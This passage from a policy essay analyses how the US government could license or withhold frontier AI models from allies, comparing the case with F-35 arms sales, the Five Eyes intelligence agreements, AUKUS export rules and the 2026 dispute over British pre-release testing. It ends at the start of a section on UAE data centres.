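A model may not keep its lead over rivals for long. If competitors can match Mythos within a year, threatening to withhold it will give Washington little leverage after that, and Washington will need a newer model to withhold. RUSI notes that some open-weight models have come close to the frontier on cybersecurity tests, although closed models keep an advantage in the hardest kinds of attack. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba.

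The two conditions also interact. While the gap is wide, allies will probably put up with unreliable supply because the alternatives are much worse. But they will use that time to look for alternatives, and once the gap narrows they will remember how Washington treated them. An administration that expects to be in office for only a few years could therefore gain from harsh terms and leave its successors to deal with the consequences.

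Some partners have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, and the Gulf states have capital and energy. But no partner has everything needed to build a frontier model, and the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the harder it tries to build the same capacity at home. Turning to China instead could leave Europe more dependent and less able to contest that dependence.

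A Chicago Policy Review article proposes that Washington tell allies what determines their level of access, when it can restrict that access, and what protects them from a sudden withdrawal. In exchange, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfers. The published parts of American policy do not cover any of the three points about access.

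### What exclusion would cost the companies

The AI companies' foreign revenue gives Washington a reason to keep supplying partners. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese news report on the company's IPO filing, Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives total revenue for that year as $4.585 billion, so foreign customers paid about $1.5 billion. Total revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, of which about $5.4 billion came from abroad if the foreign share was still a third.

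Losing that third of its revenue would have turned Anthropic's one profitable quarter into a loss. From April to June 2026, the company earned an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.555 billion, a third of which is about $3.85 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost it 48 percent of revenue, so if those costs had fallen in step with sales, Anthropic would have saved about $1.85 billion and lost roughly $1 billion for the quarter. The saving would probably have been smaller, because a training run costs the same however many customers the model has. But Anthropic might have sold some of the freed capacity to Americans.

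David Linthicum's warning in Fortune that an order like June's could cost OpenAI billions therefore seems realistic, at least for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic could survive such a loss for some time, since it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it also owed Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, and having fewer customers would make those bills harder to pay. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or reach other models.

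A general exclusion would disrupt far more foreign users than the loss of a third of revenue suggests. Nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States in September 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025), with especially heavy use per person in South Korea, Australia and Singapore. Businesses account for much of Anthropic's income, which may explain why the foreign share of revenue is so much lower.

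All these costs are for excluding every foreign customer at once, and excluding one country would cost much less. If a country accounted for 1 percent of Anthropic's foreign revenue, losing that country's business would have cost the company about $39 million between April and June, or a third of 1 percent of its sales. A small ally that quarrels with Washington therefore can't expect its own spending to protect its access.

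## The F-35 fighter: how allies buy a technology that Washington controls

The companies and the White House improvised the 2026 lists of trusted partners, but the United States has had a settled system for weapons for decades. The F-35 stealth fighter, made by the American company Lockheed Martin, is the Pentagon's largest programme shared with allies. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) counts 19 governments that have agreed to buy it. If US officials took over the AI labs and wanted to license models to allies, they would probably start from the kinds of contracts they already use for weapons.

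### A sale between governments

In a foreign military sale, the buying government sends a request to Washington, and the two governments sign a Letter of Offer and Acceptance. The Pentagon then buys the goods from the manufacturer and passes them on to the buyer. The manufacturer has a contract only with the US government, as the law firm Covington (2022) explains, so a buyer whose jets arrive late has to raise the delay with the Pentagon.

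The Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) publishes the standard terms. The buyer may use the weapons for internal security, legitimate self-defence and a few other listed purposes, such as operations requested by the United Nations. It may not modify, copy or transfer them without American consent. It must guard them about as well as the United States would and let American officials inspect them.

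Washington can suspend or cancel the sale "under unusual and compelling circumstances" when its national interest requires, even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. This right ends when the goods are delivered or the services performed, so Washington cannot cancel a jet that has arrived but can still cancel future training and repairs. The buyer also accepts US law and agrees to settle disputes by talking to Washington, without going to an international tribunal or any other third party.

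Under an ordinary commercial licence, a Danish company would sign a contract directly with the AI developer. The two sides can choose which country's law applies and which court or arbitrator hears disputes. The customer can usually do anything lawful that the developer's usage rules allow, and it rarely has to admit inspectors. But US export law still applies, as Fable 5's customers found out in June.

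A government sale has some advantages. The Pentagon buys for the foreign customer much as it buys for itself, and makes no profit. The buyer also knows that Washington supported the deal at signing. But if the US government does not export the equipment itself, the buyer must make sure that someone obtains the export licences, and Washington accepts no liability if it later withdraws them.

### What Britain's $2 billion bought

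Some allies buy the F-35 outside this system because they helped pay to develop it. The Congressional Research Service describes three levels of partner, ranked by contribution. Britain, the only country at the top level, committed $2 billion, about 8 percent of the estimated development cost. Italy paid $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million for the second level. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey paid between $125 million and $175 million each for the third.

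Congress does not review sales to partners, and one general authorisation covers exports for the shared programme. Finland, Japan, Switzerland and other later customers buy through the foreign military sales process, which includes notifying Congress.

Britain's money bought 25 percent of the votes on design and development, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK’s F-35 capability* (2025). It also secured what Britain calls "freedom of action", the ability to use the jet when and where it chooses. British companies make at least 15 percent of every F-35 by value, although Britain is buying under 5 percent of the aircraft. They have won £22 billion of contracts, twice the £11 billion that the auditors think Britain has spent on its F-35s. The contract figure is revenue rather than profit, but joining early was clearly good for British industry.

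It bought much less long-term control. The levels applied only to the development phase, which is over. Sophy Antrobus of King's College London told a House of Lords committee that the partners are now formally equal, though Britain still votes straight after the three American services (International Relations and Defence Committee, *The UK's future relationship with the US*, 2025). Justin Bronk of RUSI said at the same hearing that Britain had weakened its position by promising to buy 138 jets and ordering only 48.

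Partnership in the F-35 programme also does not guarantee access to information about it. In 2026 the Pentagon blocked publication of an annual report on F-35 production and modernisation for the first time in two decades. The British government had not seen the report by September either, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026).

### The files partners cannot make alone

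Before a mission, ground crews load the F-35 with a mission data file, which the aircraft's computers use to recognise enemy radars and plot a route that avoids them, so an old file can get a pilot killed. Bronk told the Lords that Russia alone operates more than 40 military radar systems and that they change weekly or monthly.

Allies develop and test these files with the US Air Force at shared laboratories in the United States. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* gives the staffing:

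| Laboratory | Allied staff | American staff |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Australia | 40 British, 20 Australian | 30 |
| Italy and Norway | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian | 35 |
| All other foreign customers | None listed | 40 |

The allies pay the whole cost. US policy forbids them from running independent tests outside the continental United States, and US security rules reserve some tasks for US citizens. An Air Force squadron in Florida took over the work of the F-35 Partner Support Complex in May 2026, according to DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026).

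Britain asked for its own laboratory and renewed the request in 2006, but the United States finally refused in 2009, according to the aviation analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted in TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. Britain and Australia instead got more freedom to alter their files than any other partner has.

Smaller countries might gain little from a laboratory anyway. To write a useful file, a country must first record the new radar signal, find it among terabytes of other data and work out what produced it. Bronk thinks Switzerland or the Czech Republic would do better to rely on the Americans, who are the best at this. Similarly, a small country might gain little from receiving a model's weights if it had few chips to run them on.

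Allies also depend on America for repairs. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, hold much of the technical data, and many electronic units are sealed, so customers must send them to designated facilities. Crews manage parts and load mission files through ALIS, an American-controlled computer network that ODIN is replacing. Data collected on flights goes back through the same network, and several countries have built firewalls to protect some of theirs. An ally sending sensitive questions to a model hosted in America would have the same worry about exposing its data.

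According to TWZ, Israel is the only operator with a deal to fly its jets outside the network, install its own software and do the deepest level of maintenance at home. It still gets spare parts from abroad. Israel was never one of the paying development partners, so it did not get this independence by buying a higher rank in the programme. The independence more likely comes from Israel's close relations with Washington and its own strong defence industry, and few other allies have both.

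### Turkey's removal

Turkey joined the programme in 2002 and planned to buy 100 jets. It had invested $1.25 billion by 2019, according to TWZ's *Here’s The Pentagon’s Roadmap For Booting Turkey Out Of The F-35 Program*, and its factories made about 900 of the aircraft's parts. But it was also buying the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the S-400's radars to learn how to detect the F-35, which would have endangered every country flying it.

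On 7 June 2019 the Pentagon announced that it would stop training Turkish personnel in the United States by 31 July unless Turkey gave up its purchase of the S-400. "None of the steps we are taking are irreversible," said Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition (U.S. Department of Defense, 2019). The first S-400 equipment began arriving on 12 July. On 17 July the White House removed Turkey from the F-35 programme and announced that the country would not receive the 100 jets it had on order (AIN, *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program*, 2019).

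Turkey had already bought four of those jets, according to Good Morning America. It had celebrated taking delivery of the first at a ceremony in Texas in June 2018. But the aircraft were still in the United States, so Washington could keep them. Congress later provided money to convert jets meant for Turkey to US Air Force use (Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020)).

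The Pentagon expected Turkey to lose about $9 billion of work over the life of the programme, according to Marine Corps Times' *Turkey officially kicked out of F-35 program* (2019). Janes (2019) put the US cost of moving production out of Turkey at $500 million to $600 million. President Trump said Lockheed "isn't exactly happy" about the lost sales, according to SpaceWar. The Pentagon had planned to end the Turkish contracts by March 2020 but took until 2022 to phase most of them out, so for more than two years it kept buying parts from a country that could not buy the aircraft.

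Antrobus argued to the Lords that excluding any partner would hurt everyone, including the Americans, because the programme is so interwoven. Turkey's removal shows that Washington will sometimes accept that harm. Britain would be harder to replace because it makes at least 15 percent of each jet, whereas Turkey did only 6 or 7 percent of the work. Most countries that use American AI contribute far less to making it than either country has contributed to the F-35.

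The White House removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in a day, but more than seven years later a president who wants to readmit it still has to satisfy Congress's conditions. Under a law passed after the removal, Turkey cannot receive F-35s while it has the S-400, and the administration must certify the change to Congress and then wait before any transfer. On 1 December 2026 Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to give up the Russian system and would get the jets. Turkey's defence minister had just asked for all 100 on the original terms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. The State Department responded that its position had not changed, Newdick (2026) reports in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*.

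### The "kill switch" debate

After the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025, European newspapers began asking whether Washington could also disable its allies' F-35s remotely. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry denied it outright. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office also denied it: "There is no kill switch" (Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*).

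There is no evidence that the denials were false, and Bronk gave the Lords a good reason to believe them. An enemy who discovered a hidden switch could use it to ground the American fleet.

TWZ argues that even without a kill switch, any F-35 fleet cut off from American support would soon start to become unusable. Crews could keep some jets flying for a while with stored parts and parts stripped from other aircraft, but without new mission data they would be much easier to detect and shoot down.

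Britain's experience suggests that F-35 fleets have little spare capacity. In 2024, even with full American cooperation, the share of British F-35s able to fly at least one type of mission was only about half the official target. The National Audit Office mainly blames a shortage of British engineers and a worldwide shortage of spare parts.

Bronk thinks the debate misses the main danger, which is that a United States hostile enough to withhold F-35 support would also withhold satellite communications, ammunition and help with electronic warfare, all of which European forces need to fight a serious war. This argument is persuasive for an air force but less so for AI, because Washington could cut off a model during a trade dispute while the military alliance carried on as normal.

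Canada and some European countries reconsidered their F-35 purchases that month, according to Fortune's *Trump’s trade war could claim a new victim* (2025), but they had no quick alternative. Bronk estimated that a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade to build. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing their own next fighter through a programme called GCAP, which aims to put aircraft in service from about 2035. Canada has also taken an interest in GCAP. McDougall's *Canada’s GCAP decision is about relationships, not the F-35* (2026) connects this interest to a wider push for cooperation among middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China.

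### Three ways to license a model

Washington could license a model to an ally in at least three ways. It could host the model in the United States, run it at a secure American-staffed site in the ally's country, or give the ally's government the weights. The June order tested only the first, for 18 days, so the estimates in this table are inferences. They assume the ally has no other American model to switch to.

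| Design | One day after suspension | Six months | Two years | Theft risk for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted in the United States | The model is gone | The ally uses open-weight models, if it can find chips for them | The same, with newer open models | Lowest |
| US-run site on allied soil | The model is gone, unless the contract requires notice | The ally runs open-weight models on the site's chips, if it owns and controls them | The same, on ageing chips | Higher |
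| Weights held by the ally | Everything works | The model works, but without updates, and open models may be close behind | The model works as well as ever, but newer ones far surpass it | Highest |

Washington can also limit a hosted service without ending it. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces found that SpaceX's military satellite service stopped working on equipment moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour, which crippled drones meant to chase Russian attack aircraft (Kauffmann 2026, *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble*). Elon Musk said that the US military and ultimately the President decided such limits, but Trump denied ordering this one. If a hosted AI model got worse in the same way, the customer might never learn who was responsible.

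This design is the safest for the United States because the weights never leave. Attackers could still steal customers' accounts or train a rival model on the model's answers, but the provider can watch for both.

A US-run site in the ally's country would resemble the Florida laboratories. The ally's data would stay at home, which matters for medical records and military plans. But American staff would hold the keys that decrypt the weights, and if they left, the ally would be in the same position as the Gulf investor. The United States would take a greater risk than with hosting, because foreign intelligence services, including the ally's own, could more easily reach the machines or recruit someone who works there.

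An ally that held a model's weights would at first be in a stronger position than an F-35 operator, because weights need no spare parts. But an F-35 can remain among the world's best fighters for decades, while open models are only months behind closed ones, so within a year or so the ally might do just as well with a model anyone can download. A two-year-old model might still be good enough to draft letters to patients, but using it to defend a power grid against attackers with newer models could be as dangerous as flying with an old threat file.

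Theft would also be a different kind of risk with AI models than with jets. A country that stole an F-35 would have one aircraft and years of work ahead before it could build another, while a thief who copied a model's weights could run as many copies as it had chips for. The inspections that the Pentagon relies on after arms sales would not help much, because an inspector can count jets in a hangar but cannot prove that nobody has made a second copy of a file. Even honest use would cause friction, because governments often retrain a model on their own documents, and under the standard terms for weapons that would be a modification needing American consent.

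Washington refused Britain, its closest partner on the F-35, a laboratory for the jet's data files. It would probably be at least as reluctant to hand over the weights of its best AI models, so most allies should expect one of the first two designs. One or two might negotiate better terms, as Israel did on the F-35.

### Hospitals are not air forces

No government could negotiate a letter of offer for every customer of America's AI developers. Most demand for AI is civilian, and those customers include hospitals, banks, schools and homes all over the world. By contrast, only armed forces fly the F-35. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,150 foreign orders and pledges by November 2024, which a few offices in Washington can manage one contract at a time.

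Selling AI models the way Washington sells F-35s would also be too slow. The Czech Republic signed for its F-35s in January 2024 and expects the first in 2031. An AI model that took even a tenth as long to arrive would be out of date.

A single agreement for each country would solve part of this. The general export authorisation for F-35 partners and the licence exemption for Britain and Australia under the AUKUS defence pact are precedents. But the other standard terms of American arms sales would suit AI models poorly. A government that buys American weapons may let only its own officers, employees and agents use them. If Denmark bought a model on those terms, its civil servants could use it, but a private clinic or a shipping company would need Washington's written consent, and American officials could ask to inspect how they used it.

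After a takeover, the US government would therefore probably reserve contracts of this kind for its most dangerous models and for customers such as armies, intelligence services and perhaps power companies, and sell everything else on roughly commercial terms, as American companies now sell airliners. Denmark's defence ministry might then have a signed agreement, a committee seat and some warning before a suspension, while a Danish hospital would still have an ordinary subscription that an export order could end overnight.

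## Britain, Five Eyes and the limits of intelligence channels

The spy agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intercepted communications every day through the Five Eyes alliance. If US officials took over the AI labs, the other four governments would probably keep receiving much of what American agencies learned with frontier models. They might also hope to get the models themselves through the alliance, without the contracts and committees of the F-35 program, but they have less reason to expect that. In September 2026 the White House asked two AI developers to keep new models even from Britain's official testers.

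### What the 1946 agreement covers

Five Eyes grew out of a secret agreement, now known as UKUSA, that Britain and the United States signed on 5 March 1946. Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time*. The National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, run the intelligence exchange. When the two agencies published the early documents in 2010, the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* described the agreement as still the foundation of their cooperation.

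The fullest public version is NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a revision whose wording the two agencies had informally agreed by October 1956. It requires the two countries to exchange the products of their work on foreign communications, including intercepted messages, broken codes and translations. Each side supplies these "continuously, currently, and without request". Either country needs the other's consent to withhold a product.

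Methods and techniques have weaker protection, so Britain had a stronger claim to a decoded telegram than to the technique used to decode it. Either country can unilaterally withhold methods and techniques when its "special interests" require, as long as it notifies the other and describes what it is withholding well enough to convey its importance. The draft that officials approved in November 1945, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), contains the same distinction.

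Other clauses bar either country from dealing with a third country on communications intelligence without the other's agreement, and from passing the intelligence to anyone who will exploit it commercially. Either can leave at any time by giving notice, "should either consider its interests best served by such action". The text sets no notice period and provides for no court or arbitrator.

In practice the intelligence exchange has been durable. It began five months before President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act and continued through the twelve years in which Britain had no access to American nuclear weapon designs. The exchange survived a serious quarrel over technology, which is encouraging for a partner that wants intelligence, but twelve years of close intelligence sharing did not give Britain the technology.

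Five Eyes members can lose intelligence too, even over a policy disagreement. In 1985 New Zealand refused to let an American warship visit because Washington would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut back the intelligence it shared, although New Zealand had leaked nothing. New Zealand stayed in Five Eyes, but the relationship took more than twenty years to recover fully.

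### Findings, use and weights

An American agency that has a frontier model could give a partner the model's findings, use of the model, or a copy of its weights.

A model's findings are the easiest thing to share with allies. The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos in the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI*. If the agency found a plan to attack a British port by searching intercepted messages with such a model, it could send GCHQ an ordinary intelligence report. GCHQ could use the report without knowing which model had helped, but it could not ask the model a follow-up question or check what it had missed.

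Hosted access would let British analysts put their own questions to the model, though the Americans might see them. A copy of the weights would keep the questions private. The table compares the three with the nearest rules in the 1956 text, but only by analogy, since that text was written with cipher machines in mind.

| What the partner gets | Nearest rule in UKUSA | After Washington stops sharing |
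|---|---|---|
| Findings, such as a report on foreign hackers | Each side must share unless both agree to an exception | Old reports remain, but no new ones arrive |
| Use of a model on American servers | Either side may withhold a method after notifying the other | Access ends at once |
| A copy of the weights | The same, and the agencies must agree terms for each device | The copy works, but without updates |

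One appendix allows an agency to hand over a device as a gift, loan, sale or rental, or by "rendering available". Hosted access to a model resembles a rental, and a copy of the weights is closer to a gift. The agencies therefore have a familiar way to share a model if both want to, but the appendix gives neither a right to demand one.

Even the duty to share findings has a large gap, because it covers only foreign communications. If a model finds a flaw in hospital software by reading the code, no message has been intercepted, so UKUSA does not clearly require the NSA to tell Britain. American and British cyber agencies often publish joint warnings anyway. But the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and it may want to keep a flaw secret to exploit it. It has a respectable reason, because a flaw known to five governments is more likely to leak, and once software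 makers repair it, it is useless against China or Russia. A partner that receives only findings has to trust the NSA's choice of which flaws to report.

### How markings decide who sees what

American officials control access to each intelligence document through the markings on it. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars every foreign government and foreign citizen from seeing a document unless the agency that produced it consents. It bars even permanent residents of the United States, whom the June export order exempted. REL TO, short for "releasable to", precedes a list of countries. A British official may read a document marked REL TO USA, GBR, but a Canadian official may not. The code FVEY allows release to all five members of Five Eyes.

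Officials mark individual paragraphs as well as whole documents, so the Americans may send GCHQ a report with the most sensitive parts removed. Only the agency that produced the information can widen the list of readers, so a general or diplomat who thinks Britain should see a NOFORN report has to ask that agency.

These markings do not normally apply to a private company's model. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information lets officials classify only information that the US government owns, produces or controls. An agency can classify what it learns by using Mythos, but it cannot simply mark Anthropic's weights NOFORN.

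A takeover would probably remove that obstacle by putting the weights under government control. Officials would still have to judge that disclosure could damage national security, but that would be easy for a model that can break into computer networks. If the weights were marked NOFORN, GCHQ could not hold a copy without special permission. It might still receive reports written with the model's help, as long as the NSA marked them for release. But if analysts had given the model NOFORN documents, its answers would usually need the same marking until someone reviewed them, and reviewers could easily fall behind a model that produces thousands of reports a day.

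### Britain's testers lose early access

The best public evidence of how Washington treats Five Eyes partners comes from outside the spy agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, usually before their public release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that this testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute belongs to the science ministry and gets its models from the developers. Nobody outside the agencies knows whether the NSA was letting GCHQ use the same models during the events of that autumn.

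Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that in early September Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the new model, Mythos 5.1, was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and the company said it was working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad.

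On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In June the office had also taken part in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

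The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a serious reason, because testers often use a model with its safeguards turned off, which can look for flaws in American networks as readily as in British ones. Getting the models a few weeks earlier could give US agencies time to repair the worst flaws before anyone else learned how to find them.

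The argument supports an American head start better than it supports excluding Britain until the Americans have finished. British banks and ministries run much of the same software, so each week of delay leaves them less time to prepare. Giving a small group of British testers hosted access may also add little to the risk of theft. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, the weights are already at risk in California.

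*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior US official gave Politico a broader justification: the developers are American, and Washington had applied the same policy to each earlier frontier model. That claim does not fit well with the institute's work in June, when it tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, alongside the US government. The policy may have begun with the unpublished US framework that the White House finalised in August. That framework covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), so the institute could keep testing open-weight models without anyone's permission.

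Accounts also differ on whether the White House made a request or gave an order. Most describe a request, but Butcher describes an order that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Reports of the restriction appeared two weeks before reports of the request, but the White House could have made the request privately earlier. After what happened in June, either company had good reason to treat a request as an order.

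The institute could still use Opus 5.5 after its release, like any other customer. But the public version refuses many of the dangerous requests that testers most need to try.

### How access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its objection. According to Butcher, the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied the Americans. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

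Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1 it was closer to 32 days, counting from the first reports that Anthropic had withheld the model.

It is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered, because the administration was becoming more cautious about AI in general. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's AI task force told developers to report security incidents involving their models. Britain also had something useful to offer, because the institute's tests give American officials a free second opinion. Staff at several other countries' safety institutes and some American evaluators use its testing software, Inspect, but the software is open source, so Britain could not have withdrawn it.

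There is good evidence that the institute has had close access to at least one developer's models since then. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. With their safeguards off, the two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Ordinary customers cannot turn the safeguards off, so OpenAI must have cooperated. But GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale since mid-November, so the publication date alone does not show that the institute tested it before release.

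Britain still has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. Parliament could ban developers from selling a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, and a private company that wanted British customers might well comply. A lab under US government control could obey Washington instead and withdraw from the market. Britain would then have to choose between allowing an untested model and going without it. Lobbying would be harder too, because Narayan would no longer have willing developers on his side.

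### Ukraine, March 2025

The United States can quickly stop sharing intelligence with a partner at war, as it did with Ukraine in 2025. On 28 February, President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, argued on camera in the Oval Office. The United States paused military aid on 3 March, and on 5 March the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing.

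Ukraine then lost access to commercial satellite images. It had viewed many of the American company Maxar's detailed images through a US government portal called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery. On 7 March the agency that runs the portal confirmed that it had suspended Ukraine's access. The US government, not Maxar, made that decision, and it could close Ukraine's accounts because it had bought the images.

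American intelligence had helped Ukraine aim long-range weapons and spot Russian bombers before they attacked. A Ukrainian officer told Time magazine that the pause had caused hundreds of deaths. During the pause, Russian forces recaptured most of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, including the town of Sudzha. But the Russian offensive there had started earlier and Ukraine's supply road was already under fire, so the pause probably made a bad position worse without being its main cause.

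Other allies could pass on intelligence they had collected themselves. France's defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that French intelligence was sovereign and that France would keep sharing it. He added that Britain's position was more complicated because of its intelligence ties to the United States. The Daily Mail reported that Washington had told Britain to stop forwarding American intelligence marked for release to Ukraine. Britain could still send its own material, but after decades of close cooperation its analysts would have had to work out which parts of a report came from American sources.

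Membership in Five Eyes left Britain better informed than France but less free to share what it knew. A British agency with an American model could face the same restriction. If GCHQ used the model to find a flaw in Polish railway software, the terms of access might require American consent before it could warn Warsaw.

The pause ended on 11 March, after American and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Ukraine said it was ready to accept a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did too, and the United States agreed to resume intelligence and military aid immediately. The administration had wanted Ukraine to commit to negotiations, and it got that commitment within a week. Supporters of the decision could reasonably argue that a country that shares its secrets and weapons may attach conditions. But because the tactic worked, other partners have reason to expect Washington to use it again.

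Ukraine has never belonged to Five Eyes, and the United States depends much less on Ukrainian intelligence than on British or Australian listening posts. Suddenly cutting off Britain would therefore harm the United States more than cutting off Ukraine. Ukraine's loss of satellite pictures is the part of the episode that applies most directly to AI, because a partner that gets a commercial model through an American agency, rather than under its own contract, gives another official the power to switch it off.

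### The AUKUS licence exemption

Australia and Britain, unlike Canada and New Zealand, belong to AUKUS, a 2021 security pact with the United States. The pact is best known for nuclear-powered submarines, but its members also planned to work together on technologies such as AI. American export controls hindered that work because even routine military cooperation could require months of licensing.

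In December 2023 Congress told the administration to create an exemption if Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to America's. The State Department certified in August 2024 that they did, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. It lets companies and government bodies in the three countries exchange most defence goods, technical data and services without a licence. Everyone involved must be an authorised user, the transfer must stay within the three countries, and the item must not be on a list of excluded technologies.

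The exemption covers the US Munitions List, which is for items with a specifically military purpose. A general-purpose model such as Fable 5 does not obviously belong on it. But if an American lab trained a version to choose targets for the US Air Force, that version might well count as a defence item. A British defence contractor in the scheme could then receive it without a licence, unless it fell under an exclusion. A contractor outside the scheme, or a British hospital, would still need a licence.

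BIS, which controls exports of civilian and dual-use technology, removed most of its licence requirements for Australia and Britain in April 2024, bringing them close to Canada's position. This did not protect their access to frontier models in June 2026, because BIS had dropped only existing requirements and the June letter imposed a new one.

The AUKUS exemption is more secure than many American assurances because, like Britain's 1958 nuclear agreement, it rests on a statute. But an exemption only lets American suppliers export without asking permission, and better drafting would not turn it into a requirement to export. After a takeover, the government-run lab could therefore refuse to sell Britain a model even if a valid exemption covered it.

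Congress could explicitly extend the exemption to general-purpose models and bar BIS from overriding it with letters to individual companies. Approved British and Australian users would then have some protection against another order like the one in June while the labs remained private. The United States would want strong security rules in return.

### Who could use the channel

Allied intelligence agencies are well suited to using a secret channel because they already have cleared staff, protected networks and decades of practice in handling American material. Washington also gains from helping them, because Britain and Australia collect intelligence that it wants. If American officials gave anyone abroad access to a frontier model after a takeover, GCHQ would be among the most likely recipients.

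Intelligence channels suit cyber defence nearly as well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so it can receive a secret warning and turn it into public advice. A British hospital might install an urgent security patch without learning that an American model had found the flaw. According to Butcher, the British government also plans to use frontier AI to protect its departments against cyberattacks. If those defences relied on an American model, they would need continuous access to it, and occasional reports from the NSA would not be enough.

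The intelligence channel is of little use to a hospital that wants AI to draft letters or read scans. GCHQ employs several thousand people, while the National Health Service employs about 1.5 million in England alone. Most doctors have no security clearance, and they could not paste a classified answer into a patient's record. Intelligence agencies also avoid favouring particular firms, so GCHQ could hardly give a secret American model to one British drug company and not its competitors. UKUSA's clause on commercial use reflects the same concern.

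Secrecy would also hide a loss of access from the people it affected. Anthropic's customers noticed within hours when Fable 5 went down. But if the NSA gave GCHQ an older model, or stopped sharing one kind of finding, British ministers might hear of it only from GCHQ, and Parliament and the public might never hear of it. Narayan lobbied over the AI Security Institute after a newspaper report, but newspapers would probably not report a dispute inside the secret channel.

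Most of America's partners cannot use the Five Eyes channel. Japan and South Korea host tens of thousands of American troops and have agreements with Washington on protecting military secrets. Those agreements govern how each side protects what it receives, but do not specify what the other will send. No EU member belongs to Five Eyes. Several, including Denmark, have narrower arrangements with American agencies, but others have very little. The Gulf states have American bases and weapons but are not members of the alliance. Under the UKUSA agreement, all these countries are "third parties".

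Countries outside Five Eyes have so far been able to get access to frontier models. Of the 14 countries on the partial list of Project Glasswing's new members, 11 were outside the alliance. If officials relied on existing intelligence ties after a takeover, they would start from a much shorter list, which would exclude a Japanese power company or a German software maker.

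## The UAE data centres: who owns, runs and could stop them

The United Arab Emirates is not in Five Eyes, but it is building what the US government calls the largest AI campus outside the United States. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. If the US government took over OpenAI, it would become the main tenant of a site it does not own. What happened next would depend on who controls the land, the chips, the daily operations and the models.

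### Who controls what

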